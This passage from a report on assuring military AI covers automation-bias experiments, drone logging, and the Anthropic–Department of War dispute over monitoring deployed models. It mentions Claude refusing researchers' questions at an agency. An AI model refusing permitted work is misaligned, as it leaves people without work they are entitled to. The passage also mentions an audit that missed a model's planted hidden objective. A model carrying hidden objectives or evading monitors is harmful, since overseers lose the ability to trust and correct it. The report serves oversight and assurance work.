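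Airports have long used a version of this method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A mistake would be more serious in a headquarters, because if an analyst accepted a seeded box and it reached the targeting cell, somebody might strike a farmer. The test is therefore safest in an exercise or on a separate system with no connection to live targeting. If an army seeds errors during operations, software must block them from leaving the analyst's screen, whatever the analyst decides, and remove them from intelligence records afterwards. A seeded box could still distract the analyst from a real vehicle, which is a good reason to avoid live seeding in combat.

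Analysts should know that such tests happen, but not when. If commanders use the scores mainly to punish people, analysts may start rejecting more real vehicles to protect themselves. An army that tests only in exercises avoids most of these dangers but learns less about behaviour under fire.

The method can be adapted to the staff assistant by inserting a statement that the reports do not support. But it tests only whether people notice factual errors, not whether an officer properly weighed the risk to civilians before approving a strike.

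### Experiments on automation bias

Richard and colleagues describe operators' reliance on a command system as "itself a performance variable", so testers need to measure it like any other. Most published experiments use students, civilian professionals or members of the public, and their results may not apply directly to trained military staff.

Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, while those without it responded correctly to the same events 97 percent of the time. Both groups could see the instruments that showed these events, but the aid had changed how people divided their attention.

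Professionals can also be misled by automation. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. When an automated message falsely reported an engine fire, pilots shut down the engine even though other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds later remembered at least one additional sign of fire that had not been there. These false memories resemble those aboard Vincennes and are a reason to record what the screen showed instead of relying on interviews.

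Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national-security task in which they had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to be slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off as knowledge increased. A short introduction to AI might therefore make some operators rely on it too much, but the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a training course.

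Explanations do not reliably help people judge when to trust an AI. In experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might err increased their trust and reliance, including when the trust was unjustified. In a study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), members of the public judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

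An army should therefore not assume that adding explanations improves oversight. It could run the seeded-error test with and without them. If analysts accept 8 of 40 errors without explanations and 15 of 40 with them, the explanations may be weakening oversight, even if every analyst says they are helpful.

### Contested accounts of AI-supported targeting

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, which they described as an AI system that marked suspected militants in Gaza. The main sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that a manual check of several hundred had found it about 90 percent accurate. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was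 a man.

The Israeli military disputed this, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

These accounts contradict each other about what Lavender did, but the military could have required independent examination even if officers did not carry it out. Its statement is evidence of official procedure, while the officers testified about the practice they saw. Neither side has published logs that would let outsiders check how often approvals took 20 seconds or what information officers opened.

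If the officers are right, what they checked matters more than how long they took. Confirming that a target is a man does not show whether he is a militant, so this check would miss most of the system's identification errors. An investigator would need to compare approvals with the supporting intelligence and find out how often officers rejected a recommendation and why.

Similar records would help explain the 2026 strike on the school in Minab, which press accounts attribute to outdated intelligence. An investigator would want to know when somebody last checked the building's record, whether the screen displayed that date, and whether anyone opened a newer image before approving the strike. The answers could show whether nobody was able to tell that the record was old or somebody overlooked a warning.

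## What prevents this evidence from being collected or shared?

Jamming, crashes and small batteries limit what an armed force can record, and secrecy restricts who may see it. When a military uses a commercial language model, the supplier controls the weights and the military controls the prompts, so neither can examine the whole system alone. An armed force can ease most of these problems by choosing in advance what to transmit, encrypting the rest and requiring access in its contracts. It also needs testers with time to study the evidence, but in 2025 the US defence secretary ordered his department's independent test office to cut its staff by about half.

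### Weak links and lost drones

In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and described Russian electronic warfare as a major threat to its drones. Any data the lost drones had stored but not transmitted was lost with them. Even a drone that survives may transmit nothing in flight, because an enemy can locate a transmitter by its signal.

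Suppose the vehicle detector's drone has a weak link that carries 2,400 bits per second. In an hour it could send about 1.1 MB, while the detections alone take up 216 MB. It therefore has to send a summary. Once a minute, the software could transmit:

- the number of boxes in each of ten score bands, including those too weak to display
- the drone's height and the share of frames with haze
- the model version
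- the latest fingerprint from the log's hash chain.

This fits in 100 bytes and takes a third of a second to send. While the drone was still in the air, headquarters could see that haze had increased or that scores had fallen. A compressed picture of one object, at about 10 KB, would take 33 seconds, so the drone could send only a few. Full frames have to wait until somebody recovers the drone.

A summary is useful only for answering questions that engineers thought of before the flight. The truck under the camouflage net scored 0.12, so it would add one to the count for the second-lowest band. Nobody at headquarters could tell from the count that it was a truck.

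Losses also bias the evidence. Suppose patrols later establish that the drones flew over 1,000 vehicles, 700 on flights that returned and 300 on flights that did not. The recovered logs show that the detector found 630 of the 700, or 90 percent. Its hit rate over all the flights could be from 63 percent, if it found none of the other 300, to 93 percent, if it found them all. The true rate may well be below 90 percent, because an enemy is likely to put its jammers and best camouflage in the same places. Summaries received before each loss would narrow the range a little.

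Recording also uses power. If a drone cruises on 200 watts and a full recorder draws another 10, a six-hour flight shrinks to about five hours and 43 minutes, and the recorder's weight shortens it further. Storing data in tiers reduces this loss. The army could also fit the full recorder to only one drone in ten. It should choose those drones at random, since crews might otherwise keep the more expensive, fully equipped drones away from danger, and the recordings would then cover only the easier flights.

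### What an enemy could learn from a log

In April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew tried to destroy the secret equipment and data on board, but a US investigation later found that some of it survived.

A captured log from the vehicle detector would show an enemy how sharp the camera is, where the drone patrols and which vehicles the model scores poorly. Explanations of the model's behaviour can be even more useful to an enemy. For example, learning that the detector relies on tracks in stubble would show them how to deceive it.

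Harmless records can become sensitive in combination. In January 2018 a student noticed that a worldwide map of exercise routes, published by the fitness app Strava, showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, though no single jogger's route gave away much. Under Executive Order 13526, American officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not. A record of one missed truck might be unclassified, but a year of misses sorted by net, height and weather would show an enemy how to hide from the detector. An assurance case is a compilation of this kind, so an army is most likely to keep secret the document that would most help an outside auditor.

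Encryption protects stored logs well. In public-key encryption, the drone carries a key that can only encrypt data, and the key that decrypts it stays at the base. Someone who captures the drone can't read the entries it has already encrypted, but the unit that flies the drone can't read them in the field either. If the base loses its key, no one can read them. Encryption does not fully protect the model, because the detector's weights must be unencrypted while it runs.

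Some systems delete their data when they appear to be lost. If a drone is set to wipe its data after ten minutes without a link, ten minutes of jamming would also erase the records of the flights that investigators most want to study. Deleting the log adds little protection if it is already encrypted. The army could keep the log and delete only the model's weights, since it has another copy of them at the base and the log records which version was running.

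Separate access levels limit how much any one person can leak. The manufacturer's engineers might see only scores and analysts only images, but the investigator of the missed truck needed both together. The best compromise is probably to give a small team access to everything and have it share its findings without the underlying records, although everyone else then has to trust that team.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

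For language models, the barrier is often between the military and the company that built the model. The Department of War began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to drop those limits, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, and the cases produced an unusually detailed public account of who can see what in a classified deployment.

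According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov's monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a prompt or change an answer. The company therefore could not enforce its two limits by technical means or directly see whether users kept to them.

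Before a new Claude model enters service, cloud providers and the department test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. This account comes largely from Anthropic's declarations, but the government did not rebut it.

The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war, that the model could drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that nothing in the record explained how Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, or why the department's own tests would miss drift or bias. The government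 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. In August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Even if a model never changes, its behaviour can drift when users start asking about different things. Only the department could notice this, because only it sees the prompts. The audit by Marks and colleagues gives some support to Michael's worry about hidden behaviour, because the team that could only exchange messages with the model missed its planted objective. Tests of any other supplier's model would have the same weakness.

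In the second case, which concerned a broader statute, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked the parties in April whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company replied that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

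The appeals court nevertheless upheld the exclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the supplier's motives do not matter under this statute. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on use.

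The evidence in the case included Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). These refusals appear to have happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. They are weak evidence about Claude Gov, which has different safeguards. But the appeals court had to decide only whether the Department of War's concern was reasonable, and the department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

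On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work in late February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a much larger role for the supplier. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates. OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify", partly by running and updating classifiers, that the department does not cross three red lines, on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will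 also take part.

The contract wording that OpenAI quotes covers permitted uses and the testing of autonomous systems, but not logs or classifiers. OpenAI's published account also omits whether its staff can read prompts, how long anyone keeps them, and who must act when a classifier raises an alarm. Outsiders therefore have only the company's description as evidence that it can check compliance with the red lines.

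If that description is accurate, the department excluded a supplier with no access to its deployed models and accepted one that updates software around them during use, so supplier access alone can't explain why it treated the two differently. The appeals court concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

### Should the supplier or the state do the monitoring?

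A developer knows how its model tends to fail, and may already have seen the same fault with another customer. It also has the weights, which engineers need for probes and similar methods. But if the developer can't see how the military uses the model, it can't warn anyone that a unit is using the model beyond what it does reliably.

A supplier that monitors its own product has a commercial reason to play down faults. It also gains influence over operations, or may appear to. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to exceed a limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as an offer of exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. A unit whose communications are jammed also can't depend on monitoring that runs in a supplier's cloud.

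techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article published by the British technology trade body, makes the case for independence. It argues that a state controls an AI system only if it can evaluate the system under real operating conditions without the vendor. Its example is the Anthropic dispute, in which it claims the US military had no independent way to evaluate Claude. The court record contradicts this, since the department tested each new model itself. But the tests described there examined only outputs, so the argument may still hold for a model's internal workings.

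Dividing the work could address much of both arguments. The military would run the monitors and keep the logs on its own network, and the supplier would help design the monitors and train the staff. When the staff assistant invents a troop movement, a cleared engineer could try to write an unclassified prompt that causes the same error and send it to the developer. This would not work for every fault, because some errors may depend on the secret details.

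### Contract terms for evidence

A military customer usually gets this kind of cooperation only if the contract requires it. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, studied the problem for CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They found that government bodies often understand a system less well than its supplier does, that suppliers have too little incentive to be open, and that nobody has settled who should carry out which checks.

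Powell and Oswald's remedy is a "system card" that the supplier and customer fill in together and that serves as the assurance case. It would cover matters such as the supply chain, performance, security and legal compliance. A customer that has no relationship with the supplier has to collect all the evidence itself. Powell and Oswald also recommend specially drafted contract clauses that oblige suppliers to disclose a system's properties. They illustrate the framework with hypothetical cases and call for trials on real ones, so its effect on suppliers is still unknown.

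British standard contracts do not yet fill the gap. CSIS points out that the Ministry of Defence wrote its standard conditions on intellectual property for patents, designs and technical documents. They do not reach training data, model weights, evaluation datasets or configuration files. For the staff assistant, an army could ask for terms like these:

- **Data rights:** The army owns its prompts, the assistant's outputs, its analysts' corrections and its test sets. The supplier may not train on them without permission. The army may show its test results to other government bodies.
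- **Logging interface:** The supplier provides every prompt, retrieved document, tool call, output, model version and classifier decision in a documented format. It also provides activations from an agreed layer, or runs the army's probe itself.
- **Notice of updates:** The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its standing instructions, its classifiers or their thresholds, with early access for testing. It keeps the old version available for comparison and for investigations.

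The last term has to cover more than the model. If a supplier updates a classifier that blocks certain requests, the assistant may start refusing questions it answered the day before, even though the model version has not changed. Urgent security fixes need an exception, perhaps with same-day notice and a short repeat test.

Early notice would also make Hegseth's 30-day target easier to meet. If testers received a model 30 days before its public release, they would have 60 days in all, enough for the six weeks that the staff assistant's probe was assumed to need.

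The army would also want an AI bill of materials to trace a fault to its origin. Lugo and Davis describe this as an extension of ordinary software records to datasets and training settings. A supplier may refuse to provide some of this information. Powell and Oswald say that intellectual property concerns already stop suppliers from being fully open about their data, and that suppliers often have significant bargaining power. An army has the most leverage before it signs a contract and while it can still turn to another supplier.

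### Fewer independent testers

The evidence is of little use if nobody independent has time to examine it. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983 to judge weapons separately from the programmes that buy them. On 28 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. His memorandum cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is more than $6 million for each of the 48 posts cut, so most of the saving would have to come from something other than salaries, such as contractors.

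Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes. The office oversaw more than 200 programmes at the time, so the order left at least four programmes per person. Each armed service also has its own test agency, which gives the government's argument some force, but those agencies belong to the services buying the equipment. The order did not change the office's legal duties, which include reporting to Congress before major weapons go into full production. The office's manual on testing AI adds the work of judging datasets, drift and retraining.

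A small office could make good use of its limited staff by choosing a few programmes at random each year, without warning, and recalculating their results from the raw logs. Because any programme could be chosen, all would have a reason to keep their records in order. This would work only if the office had the right to see the logs, including those held by suppliers.

In Britain, Parliament's Defence Committee found in 2025 that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy, according to CSIS. The Ministry of Defence has launched an AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions and against hostile inputs, but the arena is not yet permanent and has no defined process for passing its results to the people who monitor systems in service. CSIS recommends using those results as baselines and re-evaluating a system when its performance in service departs from them.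 For the vehicle detector, the people monitoring it in the river valley would then know that its measured hit rate in haze was 80 percent, and a fall to 70 percent would require a new test.
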